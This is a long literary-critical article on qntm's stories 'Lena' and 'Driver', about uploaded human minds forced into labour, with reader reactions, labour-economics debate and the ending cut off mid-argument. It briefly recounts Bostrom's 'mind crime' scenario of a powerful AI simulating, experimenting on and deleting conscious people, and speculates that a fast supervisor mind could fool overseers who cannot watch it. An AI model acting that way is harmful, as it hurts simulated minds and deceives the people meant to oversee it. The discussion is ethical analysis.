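# qntm's "Driver" and the forced labour of uploaded human minds

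## What world does "Driver" take over from "Lena"?

"Driver" is a short story by the British writer qntm about a copied human mind whose job is to manage other copied human minds. It is written as a dry reference article and appeared in November 2022 in his collection *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*. The technology, the trade and much of the jargon come from his earlier story "Lena".

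The author qntm (pronounced "quantum") is Sam Hughes, a programmer born in 1983. SF Encyclopedia's *qntm* entry lists four novels, among them *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, which grew out of his writing for the SCP Foundation, a collaborative horror fiction website written as the files of an imaginary agency. So he had years of practice telling stories through official paperwork. He takes an interesting hypothetical and pushes it until it breaks, according to the short biography in Penguin Random House's *qntm*. In "Lena" the hypothetical is a brain scan good enough to run on a computer.

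qntm finished a first draft of "Lena" in November 2020 and a revised version in January 2021, and readers can find it free on his website. In the 2022 hardcover, as FantLab's entry for *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* records, it opens the book on page 2, while "Driver" starts on page 68, with five unrelated stories in between. "Lena" has had a life outside the collection too. Author Wars' *Lena* traces it to *The Big Book of Cyberpunk*, an anthology of more than a thousand pages from 2023. Critics and readers have written far more about it than about "Driver". Everything in the rest of this section concerns "Lena" unless "Driver" is named.

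### An encyclopedia article about a test file

"Lena" is written as an encyclopedia article from some decades in the future, with no scenes or dialogue. Its style is much like Wikipedia's, with an opening definition followed by sections on history and technical characteristics. Its subject is a computer file called MMAcevedo, short for Mnemonic Map/Acevedo. A note at the top reads, "For the original human, see Miguel Acevedo."

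The title "Lena" comes from a photograph of the model Lena Forsén. In 1973 engineers in California wanted a picture for testing image processing, so they scanned part of her *Playboy* centrefold from November 1972, cropping it at the shoulders. Other laboratories copied the scan, usually under the spelling "Lenna", and it became a standard test image, which researchers used to compare the results of their methods. Belkin writes in *Lena, or the road not taken* that thousands of research papers used it before it fell out of favour in the 2010s. Forsén had posed for a magazine, and the engineers did not ask her whether they could use her picture for testing. *Playboy* noticed the possible copyright infringement only in 1991, after the picture had appeared on the cover of the journal *Optical Engineering*.

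qntm calls MMAcevedo the "standard test brain image", and the parallel with the photograph depends on a double meaning. To a photographer an image is a picture. To a programmer it can also be a complete record of a system's state, saved as a file, which a computer can load and set running again. Belkin sees the story as taking the same step, from a copied picture of a person to a copied mind.

qntm told readers that Henrietta Lacks had been on his mind as well. Lacks was an American cancer patient whose tumour cells doctors took in 1951 without her knowledge. The cells kept dividing in the laboratory, and researchers around the world still grow and sell their descendants. At least one reader got there without help: a commenter under shkspr.mobi's *Book Review* (2023) was sure that the story had its basis in her case. It is arguably the closer precedent of the two, since the thing that spread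 was living material and an industry grew up around it. The photograph adds the triviality. Engineers used Forsén's face for decades mainly because other engineers already had.

### From one volunteer to ten million workers

In "Lena", researchers at the University of New Mexico scan the living brain of Miguel Acevedo, a neurology graduate who volunteered, on 1 August 2031. Earlier brain scans crashed when simulated, but his runs successfully.

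Both stories depend on three terms. An upload is a human mind copied from a brain scan and run as software, which philosophers and engineers also call a brain emulation. The image is the stored file, and an instance is one running copy started from it. Starting an instance does not use up or alter the image, so an operator can start a million instances from the same file. Each wakes with Acevedo's memories up to the moment of the scan and has its own experiences from then on. When an operator shuts an instance down, those new experiences are lost unless somebody saves its state.

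The first instance runs on 10 August 2031, at about a twelfth of the speed of a living brain. It reports extreme discomfort, later traced to a badly configured simulation of touch, and asks the researchers to stop. They do, after seven minutes and fifteen seconds as the instance experiences time. Such requests are no longer honoured after the research phase.

For the next eighteen years Acevedo keeps some control. Laboratories make more than eighty copies of the file, each with his permission or, from 2043, that of an organisation he has founded to manage the rights. In 2049 it emerges that people have been sharing the image and experimenting on it without asking him. His attempt to stop them leads to a series of American court decisions that he has no right to control how others use his brain image. After that anyone can copy it, and it becomes the most widely used human brain image in the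 world.

In qntm's telling, the courts rule on something like Acevedo's ownership of a file, and whether the running copies might have an interest of their own in the outcome does not come up. When he loses, the copies lose whatever protection his ownership had given them. The only other protection qntm mentions is laws in several countries against using this particular image. The review of *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* on the blog Call to Reason describes it as grim and entirely believable that an enthusiastic student volunteers for research and ends up without legal rights over his own upload.

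By the time of the article, between 6.5 and 10 million instances of MMAcevedo are running at any given moment. qntm also gives a running total of more than 152 billion subjective years. Subjective time is time as an instance experiences it, and faster hardware fits more of it into an hour. Late in Acevedo's life, operators run uploads in banks of millions at a hundred times normal speed. Ten million instances at that speed would experience only a billion years per calendar year, so the total implies faster machines or, at some point, many more copies. Acevedo lives to see most of this, and before he dies in 2073 he calls the upload the greatest mistake of his life and wishes that every copy could be deleted.

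### How operators get an image to work

"Workload" is the trade's term for the task an instance has to do. MMAcevedo's workloads range from driving vehicles and operating warehouse drones to analysing a company's finances. The instance is a whole person with opinions about its situation, so the operator's main problem is securing its cooperation.

Acevedo's upload is unusually easy to put to work because he was scanned in 2031, before an upload industry existed and before he had read any fiction that foresaw one. His instances wake up cheerful and ask how much time has passed, which experiment they are in, and whether they can talk to the original Acevedo. Nearly everyone scanned later knows what uploads are for, and their instances wake disoriented and soon panic. Operators have to calm or break these instances before using them, which takes computing time. With MMAcevedo they can skip most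 of that and use 99.4 per cent of the running time for suitable work.

Operators protect this good mood with lies refined by trial and error. The best false date to give an instance is the second quarter of 2033, because an eager young scientist would then expect to find himself in a busy laboratory, and he gets on with the job. If the operator says 2031 or 2032, the instance grows suspicious because its simulated surroundings are too good for that year. If the date is in the 2040s or later, it asks about politics and how society has changed. If the date is after 2100, it reacts with disbelief or alarm.

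Operators explain the living Acevedo's absence by telling the instance that he cannot come this once because the research has gone so well that he is overworked. When a task requires the instance to know the true year, they give it a short, largely invented history of the world and a matching life story for Acevedo. Instances withdraw and stop cooperating if they learn that he has died, so operators always say he is "alive and well and enjoying a productive retirement", however many years after 2073 the conversation takes place.

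The industry uses procedures called red-washing and blue-washing on uploads it cannot trick into cooperating. qntm doesn't define these terms, or "red motivation", which he also mentions. Many readers take red to mean pain, which fits the remark that MMAcevedo does respond to red motivation, though poorly, but blue is harder to guess. The vagueness is realistic, since an encyclopedia would link such terms to their own pages, and it leaves readers to work out what an industry might want to refer to by colour.

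Lies and pressure can extract only a limited amount of work from MMAcevedo. On menial tasks, the quality of its output drops after 200 to 300 subjective hours at a work ratio of 0.33, and it openly revolts within another 100. qntm does not explain the ratio either, but it most naturally means the share of an instance's subjective time spent working, which makes 0.33 an eight-hour day. If the hours include rest, the instance works acceptably for some eight to twelve days and rebels before the end of its seventeenth, after at most about 130 hours of labour. On hardware running at a hundred times normal speed, everything from the cheerful awakening to the revolt fits into four hours of the operator's time. The operator can then start another instance from the same file, which has no memory of the last.

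These figures are poor by the industry's standards. Images made specifically for such work commonly run at a ratio of 0.50 or more, which on the same reading means a working day of at least twelve hours, and they "remain relatively docile for thousands of hours after orientation". Two thousand hours at a ratio of 0.50 would yield a thousand hours of labour, nearly eight times what MMAcevedo produces. qntm doesn't explain whose brains these are or what made them so docile, but he mentions that some of the people behind later images were scanned against their will.

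qntm does not explain why people repeat the persuasion at every start instead of persuading one instance, saving it, and copying the saved version, but retrained copies suggest a problem with that approach. People have taught versions of MMAcevedo nearly every living language, and those versions are mostly useless because years of simulated lessons have left them exhausted or rebellious. A saved instance keeps its fatigue and grievances along with what it has learned, and much of the fresh image's value comes from having neither.

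### Context drift

The fresh image has a weakness of its own, which qntm calls context drift. The file stays as it was in 2031, so MMAcevedo's knowledge becomes more outdated as the world changes. Its analytical work, once its strong point, has been getting measurably worse since the early 2060s. By 2075 its English and Spanish sound slightly antiquated, and instructors often have to reword what they want. According to the article, the languages will eventually have changed so much that operators can use it only for jobs they can explain in pictures.

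MMAcevedo's most important gap in knowledge is the upload industry. The gap is a defect, since an analyst who has never heard of a major part of the economy will misjudge the rest of it, but it is also why the instances wake up happy. An operator who wants a better-informed worker has to start from a newer scan, and because people scanned later know what happens to uploads, their uploads are less likely to wake up happy.

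Individual instances also wear out. With ideal care an instance develops dementia at 59, and under heavier workloads serious mental illness can set in within one or two subjective years. The oldest on record died at a subjective age of 145. A reader on the Goodreads page for *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* copied out that last sentence as a favourite. It is a good example of how the story works, because it reads like a battery test result until the reader considers that someone lived those years.

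### The tone

Nobody the reader meets in "Lena" is cruel in the ordinary sense. The imagined encyclopedist reports performance and has no opinion about whether any of this should happen. The words "docile" and "orientation" appear in the same sentence as the work ratio. The lie about the retirement is accompanied by a prediction that it should keep working for as long as the image remains usable. The article even changes its pronoun for the same mind, using "he" when it describes the emulated Acevedo waking up and asking questions and "it" when it turns to what an operator should tell MMAcevedo.

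Readers have reacted to this voice differently. The reviewer on Bookclubs' *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories* page likens it to an engineering journal, with unexplained acronyms, and reads the story as a cheerful dig at the technology business. Several Goodreads reviewers found it horrifying. When someone shared "Lena" on the discussion site LessWrong, in a post now listed as *Fiction Lena MMAcevedo*, the content warning read "Subtle horror", and the first reply was "Subtle?" The humour and the horror are hard to separate because the funniest lines tend to treat a person as equipment.

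Commenters in the same LessWrong thread then raised a more serious doubt, about whether ordinary people in this future really think such things acceptable. One pointed to factory farming, which continues although many people object to it. Another answered that the uploads are human, and that people find human suffering much harder to explain away. qntm gives the doubters a little support. Human rights groups oppose the scan from the start, and some countries ban the image, presumably for a reason. But the article mentions these objections only a sentence at a time, while it spends a long paragraph on which year to tell the upload it is. The encyclopedist evidently expects readers to need that advice more.

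## What happens in "Driver"?

In "Lena", human operators apparently lie to the uploads, calm them and restart them, and qntm never explains how the operators keep up with millions of instances. In "Driver", another upload does this work.

### Publication

"Driver" is the seventh of the ten stories in *Valuable Humans in Transit and Other Stories*, which qntm self-published. Bookclubs dates the collection to 6 November 2022, and Author Wars lists a $2.99 ebook and two print editions. According to FantLab's table of contents, "Driver" takes up six pages in the hardcover, about three-quarters the length of "Lena".

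"Driver" is harder to get hold of than "Lena". The reviewer at Call to Reason says almost all of the collection's stories are free on qntm's website, without naming the exceptions, and "Driver" seems to be one of them. Ed Erwin, a Goodreads reviewer who admires both stories, says "Lena" is free on the author's blog but doesn't say the same of "Driver". No anthology seems to have reprinted "Driver" either, and by April 2025 a reader on Bookclubs thought the whole collection had gone out of print. This is probably much of the reason "Lena" gets more attention, since anybody can share a link to it.

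qntm himself calls "Driver" a "follow-up" to "Lena", according to Callibso, who reviewed the book in German on Goodreads. The label is a loose one, and it doesn't tell us whether Miguel Acevedo or his upload appears again. In July 2022 qntm had told a reader that he was working on expanded material about the world of "Lena". "Driver" came out four months later and may be that material, or part of it, but there is no confirmation from him.

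### An image that manages images

Readers without the book have to piece the story together from short reviews, which agree on the outline. Callibso, a Goodreads reviewer, describes a report in the style of a scientific article on what becomes of a "snapshot of the living brain", a phrase that also appears near the start of "Lena". The resulting image's job is to manage other virtual images. Another Goodreads reviewer, Aiden Aprt, calls the story "another Wikipedia entry" about an uploaded consciousness, so its form is evidently close to that of "Lena".

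In his Goodreads review, Oleksandr Zholud quotes part of a sentence from "Driver" to explain why images need to be controlled. Images left alone tend to get stuck in certain conditions, which qntm lists. The list is entirely jargon, but "Lena" helps explain most of it.

It begins with "very low quality-of-work (boredom/confusion) states", in which an instance still works, but badly. MMAcevedo's output similarly declines before it rebels, and confusion is to be expected in a mind that has to take instructions in a world decades newer than its memories. A manager could presumably help with either problem by changing the task or explaining it again.

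"Driver" next mentions "non-functional protest states". These sound like the open revolt in "Lena", but the term describes a refusal to work as a malfunction. A factory manager would call the same refusal a strike and at least have to ask what the strikers wanted.

The "permanent blue/red condition loops" are more obscure. They recall the red-washing and blue-washing of "Lena", and the slash suggests that blue and red are a pair, perhaps reward and punishment. Automation could cause such a loop. If a program applies red motivation whenever an instance stops working, and the treatment leaves the instance unable to work, the program will keep applying it until somebody intervenes. If this guess is right, the loop would be a fault in the management as much as in the worker, and a good reason to want a manager with some judgement. But qntm may mean something else, such as a mind that keeps reliving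 its conditioning after the operator has stopped.

The last item on the list is "end states". In computing, an end state is one that a process does not leave. For an upload, it could mean catatonia, the brain death that "Lena" records for its oldest instance, or a condition that operators consider not worth repairing.

The reviewers say much less about the supervisor image itself. None of them gives its name or says whose brain was scanned, when, or whether that person agreed to it. Zholud writes that the image was "made to control other images", which might mean that someone commissioned the scan for this purpose, or only that operators later used an existing image this way. The reviewers also don't report how it manages the others. It might talk to them, deceive them, apply red and blue motivation, or simply decide which ones to delete. Callibso's word "Schicksal", meaning fate, suggests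 that the article follows the image through some kind of history, but he doesn't reveal how it ends.

Graham P., also on Goodreads, writes that both stories concern humans "integrated into one downloaded image", which could mislead readers into thinking the industry merged several people into a single mind. Nothing in "Lena" works that way and no other reviewer mentions it, so this is probably loose wording.

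### Why the supervisor would be an upload

Zholud's quotation explains why the images need supervision, but not why the supervisor should also be an image. A possible answer can be inferred from the figures in "Lena", though qntm is not known to have argued it in "Driver".

At a hundred times normal speed, an instance of MMAcevedo on menial work revolts after three to four hours of the operators' time. If the operators replace each instance as it revolts, a bank of one million will produce between 250,000 and 333,000 revolts an hour, or roughly 70 to 90 every second. If they start the whole bank at once, there will be no revolts for about three hours, and then all one million people will refuse to work within about an hour of each other.

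Humans would also be too slow to talk to. When an operator takes five seconds to answer a question, an instance at that speed waits more than eight minutes. A ten-minute conversation would take up nearly seventeen hours of its life. The operator could slow the instance down to talk, but it would then lose the speed that made it attractive.

The problem is clearer in terms of staffing. Neither story gives a ratio, but suppose that one person can supervise twenty workers at normal speed; the exact number matters little. A million instances running at hundredfold speed experience as much in an hour as 100 million people do. Supervising them would take five million humans on duty at once, or five for every instance. Even if the instances need supervision only while working, a third of their time, there would still be more supervisors than workers, and the supervisors would all want salaries.

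An upload running at the same speed as the workers it supervises removes this difficulty. Twenty workers need one supervisor, so a bank of a million needs 50,000, which adds 5 per cent to the computing bill. The operator could have used that capacity for 50,000 more workers, so the supervisors are worth running if they raise the output of the others by more than 5 per cent. That doesn't seem hard when the alternative is a workforce that regularly stops working altogether. Once a suitable image exists, the operator can copy it as often as necessary.

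The best reason to doubt this calculation is that an operator could replace the supervisors with a timer, which would be cheaper. MMAcevedo's work stays acceptable for at least 200 subjective hours, so a simple program could delete every instance at that point and start a fresh one, and no revolt would happen that anyone had to notice.

The timer might well be enough for MMAcevedo on menial tasks, though it throws away a third of the useful life of instances that would have lasted 300 hours. It works less well for jobs in which an instance has to learn something, because the learning disappears with the instance. It also does little for the other images in "Lena", which wake disoriented and panic, because somebody has to calm them at every start and the timer makes starts more frequent. It cannot distinguish a confused instance, which needs a clearer instruction, from one that is pretending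 to be confused. Ordinary monitoring software might be able to, but people in qntm's future still run human minds to operate warehouse drones, which suggests that their other software isn't very capable.

So a supervisor image is easiest to justify when the workers are difficult, or valuable enough to keep. This fits the line in Zholud's review, which is about images in general.

### Who manages the manager?

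A supervisor image is also a human mind, and presumably gets bored and resentful like the rest. If 50,000 supervisors need managers at the same rate of one to twenty, that adds 2,500 images, then 125, then six or seven. Together, these upper layers add only about another quarter of a percentage point to the computing bill. The few at the top could report to a human, who would read summaries or slow them down for a meeting.

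Endurance is more of a problem. The most docile images in "Lena" last for thousands of subjective hours, but at a hundred times normal speed, 2,000 of those hours pass in twenty hours outside. Even a supervisor that lasted that long would need replacing about once a day. The replacement would start from the stored file and know nothing about its twenty workers, unless the operator had given it notes or saved a more experienced version, which would also preserve its exhaustion.

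MMAcevedo is easy to use because he has never heard of the upload industry. The supervisor, an upload whose job is to get other uploads out of protest states and conditioning loops, can hardly stay that ignorant for long. It would see what happens to minds like itself, and it could work out that it is one of them. Operators might disguise the job, for instance by telling the supervisor that it is handling messages from human staff at a remote site. Otherwise, they would need an image that understands the situation and cooperates anyway, whether from fear, ambition, indifference or some belief that it is helping. The missing details of "Driver" matter most here, because which of these is true affects much of the story, as well as how far one can blame the supervisor.

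### The title

qntm doesn't seem to have explained the title publicly, and at least three meanings are available.

A programmer would probably think first of a device driver, the software that turns an operating system's general requests into the exact commands a particular device, such as a printer, needs. An upload that takes an operator's orders and gets difficult minds to carry them out does much the same thing, with the workers in the position of the printer. Since qntm is a programmer, and the word "image" in "Lena" already has both a computing sense and an everyday one, he almost certainly noticed this.

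In everyday use, a driver is someone who drives a vehicle. MMAcevedo's workloads include driving, and another story in the collection, "The Frame-by-Frame", takes place inside the software of a self-driving car. But no reviewer mentions a vehicle in "Driver", so this meaning may serve mainly to make the title look harmless.

The third meaning comes from plantation slavery, where a driver was a person, usually enslaved himself, who made other enslaved people work. Solomon Northup, a free Black man from New York whom kidnappers sold into slavery in 1841, described the position in his memoir *Twelve Years a Slave* (1853). Drivers on the Louisiana plantations he knew wore whips around their necks and had to use them on their own gangs. Drivers who held back were whipped themselves. Northup was a driver for years under a cotton planter named Edwin Epps. He taught himself to bring the lash within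 a hair's breadth of people without touching them. To satisfy Epps, who was watching from a distance, they writhed and screamed as if he had hit them.

This sense closely fits the reported plot, in which the supervisor is the same class of property as the people it supervises. Zholud uses the word "slavery" for what happens to MMAcevedo in "Lena", so an ordinary reader could make the association, although none of the reviewers applies it to the title of "Driver". Northup's trick also suggests a risk that the sums above leave out. He could fool Epps because Epps was across a field. A human owner would know far less than Epps did about what was happening under a supervisor that lives a hundred times faster, and the supervisor would have hours to prepare for each check.

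### What readers thought of it

Some readers rated "Driver" as highly as "Lena". Zholud gave five stars only to those two stories in the book. Erwin picked out both as very strong and found the industrial use of uploaded people "pretty horrific". Another Goodreads reviewer, writing in German, gave each four stars. Callibso thought the detached style suited "Driver" and liked the way so short a piece hints at ethical questions. The reviewer at Call to Reason liked its mixture of practicality and dark humour, which he had also enjoyed in the first story.

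Aprt disagreed. He gave "Lena" four and a half stars and called the reality of it horrifying, but he gave "Driver" three stars and the only thumbs-down in his review because he couldn't see "much substance or purpose" in it. Although he doesn't elaborate, his complaint begins with the form, and a second imaginary encyclopedia article is bound to have less effect than the first. Readers of "Lena" have to work out from the technical prose that the file is a person. When they reach "Driver" sixty pages later, they already know this and have only the management structure left to discover.

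More reviewers leave the story unmentioned than criticise it. On the book's main Goodreads page, ten reviewers mention "Lena" by name and six mention "Driver". The Bookclubs reviewer, an enthusiast for fiction about engineering, doesn't include it in his three favourites. These numbers are small and come from people who chose to write a review. "Lena" may also get more mentions because it comes first in the book and many readers had read it online before they bought the collection.

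## Is this a story about present-day labour or a forecast?

"Lena" set off long arguments online about whether brain uploading could work and whether a copy would be the same person. In January 2022 qntm responded with an essay on his website called "'Lena' isn't about uploading". "Driver" came out that November, so the essay is only about "Lena".

### The appetite for invisible workers

qntm argues that "Lena" is a worrying story because of appetites people already have. The upload industry offers a business its ideal, in which "all of the humanity of your workforce is abstracted away behind an API". An API, or application programming interface, is the set of commands through which one program asks another to do something. Whoever sends the command needn't know what happens on the other side. qntm lists the things such an employer can stop thinking about, from pensions and parental leave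 down to bathroom breaks, and then adds wages.

His present-day example is the gig economy, in which people take short jobs through an app without becoming employees. He says Uber's drivers work for an algorithm that works for Uber's executives.

qntm has little patience for the question of whether an upload would be human or deserve rights. Some groups of people are already exploited and ignored because others consider them less than human. He thinks any reader could easily name four, and that nobody needs "fictitious, magical uploads" to raise the subject. The phrase shows that he puts little weight on the technology, but not whether he thinks brain scanning could one day work.

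In MetaFilter's *I am just a science fiction writer* (2022), a discussion of the essay, one reader accepted the correction and admitted to being ashamed of having missed the point. Another, a literature graduate, wanted to roll their eyes at an author insisting on the correct reading. qntm had already answered that complaint in a comment on 26 January, writing that readers get an opinion about what a thing is about, "but I do too". The novelist Charles Stross sided with qntm. Stross gets fan mail for his novel *Accelerando* from people who think its future is a utopia, although almost all of humanity is extinct by the end.

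The essay is the best available evidence of what qntm meant by "Lena", but it is weaker evidence about "Driver", which he had not yet published.

### How well this fits "Driver"

The Uber comparison arguably fits "Driver" better than "Lena", the story it was written about. The operators in "Lena" can hardly forget that their workers are human, because they have to know which year an instance believes it is and what to tell it about Acevedo's retirement. In "Driver", a supervisor image can handle all that, so the operator just sends an order and gets back finished work, which is what an API is supposed to provide.

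In a February 2026 Hacker News thread titled *Lena by qntm (2021)*, a reader called TophWells wrote that real employers can't switch workers off, so they put barriers between workers and decision-makers, if possible by keeping them in separate countries. In "Lena", complaints never reach anyone who might have to fix the problem. In "Driver", they presumably do reach a person, but that person is also company property and can't change the terms.

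The comparison fails in one respect, because Uber uses software to do a taxi dispatcher's job, while the industry in "Driver" uses a human mind. A closer modern equivalent of the supervisor image might be a warehouse shift manager who enforces head office's targets and has to meet some of his own. The essay doesn't discuss such managers. It is about what people at the top want, while much of the interest of "Driver" lies in someone near the bottom who carries it out.

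The essay may also help explain the title. If qntm was thinking about Uber drivers in January, the ordinary sense of "driver" might have been part of the joke in November. The only evidence for this is the coincidence, and "driver" is a common word.

Few readers have applied the labour reading to "Driver" by name. One of them, nice_byte, commented in stickynotememo's thread, reading both stories as a commentary on how capitalism dehumanises people and finding them as relevant as ever.

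### But Uber drivers can quit

One reader who was disappointed by the essay objected that Uber drivers choose this work over other jobs, and that if the company closed they would have to take jobs they evidently like less. The reader added that anyone who calls this exploitation has to show that it is, and that driving for Uber is nothing like thousands of years of torture in a computer.

Other readers replied that people often choose the best of several terrible options. One noted that factories that employed children also offered them something better than the alternative, and countries banned child labour anyway. Another brought up the ultimatum game, in which a stranger offers two people $100 if they can agree on how to split it. The first proposes a split, and the second accepts or refuses it. If the second refuses, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested second player would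 accept one dollar, but people often refuse offers like that because they find them unfair. So a deal can leave both sides better off and still be unfair to one of them.

The argument then turned to pay. One side said that gig companies had found a way around the minimum wage, and the other said that Uber drivers earn more than the minimum much of the time. Nobody in the discussion could settle whether drivers still do after paying for fuel, insurance and repairs, or whether the waiting between trips counts as work.

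The objection succeeds against anyone who thinks a gig driver and an instance of MMAcevedo are in the same position. A driver can close the app, but an instance can't leave, and the operator can delete it if it refuses to work. But qntm's argument is about what employers want, and it only requires that some of them would go further if their workers couldn't leave. The gig economy is good evidence that companies like labour they don't have to look after, but much weaker evidence of how far they would go, since saving on sick pay is far less extreme than using red motivation.

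A commenter called nullc in stickynotememo's thread argued that the situation in "Lena" is in one sense more ethical than the partial control Amazon or Uber has over people, because anybody can see what is wrong in "Lena", while partial control is easier to overlook.

### The same stories as a forecast

An author can decide what he meant, but readers may still ask whether an industry like the one in "Driver" could exist. As one reader pointed out on MetaFilter, fiction about possible future problems is worthwhile too.

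Two well-known non-fiction books take the question seriously. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson tries to work out what an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", would look like. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses some of the same issues in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a chapter on "multipolar" futures, in which no single power is in control.

Both begin with the economics of copying. A firm that needs another good accountant today has to find or train one, but if the accountant is a file, the firm needs only more hardware. Competition between copies should then push wages down towards the cost of running one more copy, which is an upload's equivalent of subsistence. Employers can also fill every post with copies of the few best candidates, so who gets copied matters much more. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand humans.

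None of this requires anyone to force an upload to work, and three objections to qntm's industry suggest that force would waste money.

### Saving a rested copy

TophWells found it odd that operators repeat the cooperation procedure every time they start an upload instead of doing it once and saving the result. Operators would gain little from saving the result with MMAcevedo, since they already get useful work out of 99.4 per cent of its running time. They would gain more with images that wake up in a panic.

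The operator can save more by cutting out rest. If a work ratio of 0.33 means an eight-hour day, the operator pays for three hours of computing to get one hour of labour. The operator could instead save an instance that is briefed, willing and well rested, run a copy for a single eight-hour shift, delete it, and start another from the same file. Output per hour of running time would roughly triple, because nearly all the computing would go into work. No instance would get near the 300 or more subjective hours at which MMAcevedo revolts.

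Hanson and Bostrom both expect something similar. Hanson calls a short-lived copy a "spur" if it is made for one task and ends or retires when the task is done. An em could send out many spurs each day and remember a life of leisure, because it never gains the memories of the copies that did the work. In a passage headed "Voluntary slavery, casual death", Bostrom considers replacing tired workers with fresh copies of a rested one.

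qntm has acknowledged the point. He told readers that he left saved copies out partly because they would have made life better for MMAcevedo. That is a novelist's reason, and it counts in favour of TophWells's view that "Lena" is a parable whose technology qntm contrived to suit the story. Saved copies wouldn't have to be kind, though. An operator could just as easily save an instance that red motivation had already broken, and every copy would wake up remembering it.

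This objection also removes most of the need for a supervisor image on short tasks, because workers who exist for one shift have little time to get bored or organise a protest. A supervisor would still be useful on long projects, where instances have to keep what they learn.

### Software without a mind

Belkin, writing in 2026, thinks there will probably never be demand for simulated brains as workers. AI already matches or beats qntm's uploads at many of the jobs in "Lena", including translation and writing reports. Human brains evolved for survival, and Belkin likens flying a drone with a simulated brain to doing long division with a real one. The most advanced complete wiring diagram of a brain so far is of a fruit fly's, which has 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many.

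This is the hardest of the three objections to answer. Hanson's forecast depends on emulation arriving before other software reaches human ability. He thought that software would take centuries to get there at past rates of progress. That view was defensible in 2016, but few people would hold it now. Bostrom's chapter also suggests that even if uploads came first, they might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs because those were cheaper, until the economy ran without anyone conscious in it.

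Belkin is less convincing in comparing this to the end of physical slavery, which the essay also attributes to better technology. In *Time on the Cross* (1974), the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman found that slavery in the American South was still profitable on the eve of the Civil War. It ended there because of a war and a change in the law. If uploads never have to work, it will be because something cheaper was available first, and that won't protect any upload that somebody does find profitable.

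Mindless software would make both the supervisor image and the uploads it supervises unnecessary. It is hard to imagine software that could manage uploads but couldn't do their jobs. A program that could tell a confused analyst from one pretending to be confused could probably do a fair amount of the analysis.

A reader called matheist wrote in stickynotememo's thread that language models have made "Lena" obsolete. Someone replied that by this logic *Romeo and Juliet* is obsolete because Romeo could have sent Juliet a Snapchat message. Others thought language models had made the story more relevant. Mercator (2023), in *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective*, had already compared context drift to a chatbot whose training data stops at a certain date. A friend of Mercator's asked Snapchat's AI who ruled England, and it named Elizabeth II, who had died the year before. Mercator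 also connects the ethical abuses in the story with AI companies that outsource data labelling to firms exploiting African workers.

By February 2026, some readers had AI agents in mind, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. One took "Lena" to be about "spinning up workers" who have no rights, and thought a new era of slavery was approaching as companies start millions of copies of AI systems. In stickynotememo's thread, Joeri worried that people could be repeating the mistake in the story. Another reader, morningsam, compared the lies told to MMAcevedo with the sob stories that users once put into their prompts to get better answers, but added that nobody can know yet whether the ethical points apply to language models.

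### Volunteers

The third objection is that an industry able to copy anyone would copy people who want the job. In a December 2023 discussion of "Lena", one reader asked whether there wasn't a single fanatic in the world who would be excited to copy himself to do drudge work forever. One would be enough, since the industry could run ten million copies of him.

Volunteers might win out over forced workers because they could be cheaper. Suppose an hour of computing costs a dollar. A forced worker costs that dollar plus whatever the operator spends on deceiving, calming and watching him, while a volunteer costs the dollar plus a wage. If both do the same work, force is cheaper only while the wage is higher than the cost of coercion. If there is one volunteer and he wants fifty cents an hour, the operator may well prefer force. But if there are many volunteers, all of whom can be copied, competition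 drives the wage towards zero and force loses its advantage. On the earlier assumption of one supervisor to twenty workers, supervision alone costs five cents an hour per worker, so a volunteer who didn't need it would be cheaper at a wage of four cents, and would probably work harder too.

Employers then select uploads for willingness as well as skill. They order more copies of those who work long hours without complaint, and after a while most of the workforce descends from them. Hanson expects uploads to be workaholics by present standards and mostly untroubled by the ending of a spur, a copy made for a short task. Bostrom considers both hired uploads and owned ones. Only a very few people would have to accept slavery voluntarily for their copies to fill an economy.

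"Lena" already contains a hint of this process. The images made specifically for menial work stay docile far longer than MMAcevedo, and an industry could get such images by choosing the right people as well as by mistreating the wrong ones. But no volunteer can beat MMAcevedo on price, because after the court decisions anybody can copy the file for free. An operator who already has it and knows how to handle it may see no reason to change. Competition would make such operators poorer than their rivals, but it wouldn't necessarily stop them, and it wouldn't affect an owner who isn't trying to make money.

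Of the three objections, this one weakens "Driver" the least. Even willing workers misunderstand instructions and get bored, and a million of them running at a hundred times normal speed would still be too fast for human managers. Hanson's em economy has many bosses, and he expects them to run faster than their subordinates so that nobody waits long for a decision. A supervisor image would fit easily into that economy, though it would have less use for red motivation and might be paid a salary.

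## Would making uploads work like this be a mind crime?

MMAcevedo did not choose his job, and the images in "Driver" protest often enough to need a supervisor. Their treatment may be a mind crime, a term from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An economy of willing, salaried uploads might not wrong anybody.

Bostrom was concerned with a different culprit, a powerful AI that does harm inside its own computations. He listed this among the ways such an AI could go disastrously wrong. To study human psychology, it might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, experiment on them, and delete them once it has learned what it needed, much as scientists kill laboratory rats after an experiment. *Law without law* (2017) quotes a passage that describes the same danger in an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions but "causes great destruction just by thinking".

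In qntm's stories, people run copies of humans knowingly and for profit. *Mind crime*, a short entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines the term as a type of AI failure, which would exclude both stories. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics what duties do we owe a sentient digital mind*, Nathan Rourke's book *Mind Crime* (2025) applies the term more widely, to the abuse, exploitation and suffering of digital minds in general, so a company could commit a mind crime too. The wider sense seems better, since who runs the computer makes no difference to the victim. "Driver" is somewhat closer to Bostrom's case than "Lena" is, because one mind inside the computer acts on others, but the supervisor image doesn't contain the minds it manages.

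Nobody seems to have written about "Driver" as a mind crime. Charles Stross discussed "Lena" in his blog post "Crimes against Transhumanity", but that was in July 2022, before "Driver" appeared. The LessWrong thread comparing the upload industry to factory farming was also about "Lena". A Goodreads reviewer named Gavin comes closest to covering both stories. He wants "Lena" on every philosophy of mind syllabus, and he thinks the whole collection is about how badly our moral intuitions handle new kinds of people.

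### The argument

The case against the industry rests on three claims: a faithful emulation of a suffering brain suffers, equal suffering matters equally whatever the mind runs on, and the industry causes this suffering on purpose.

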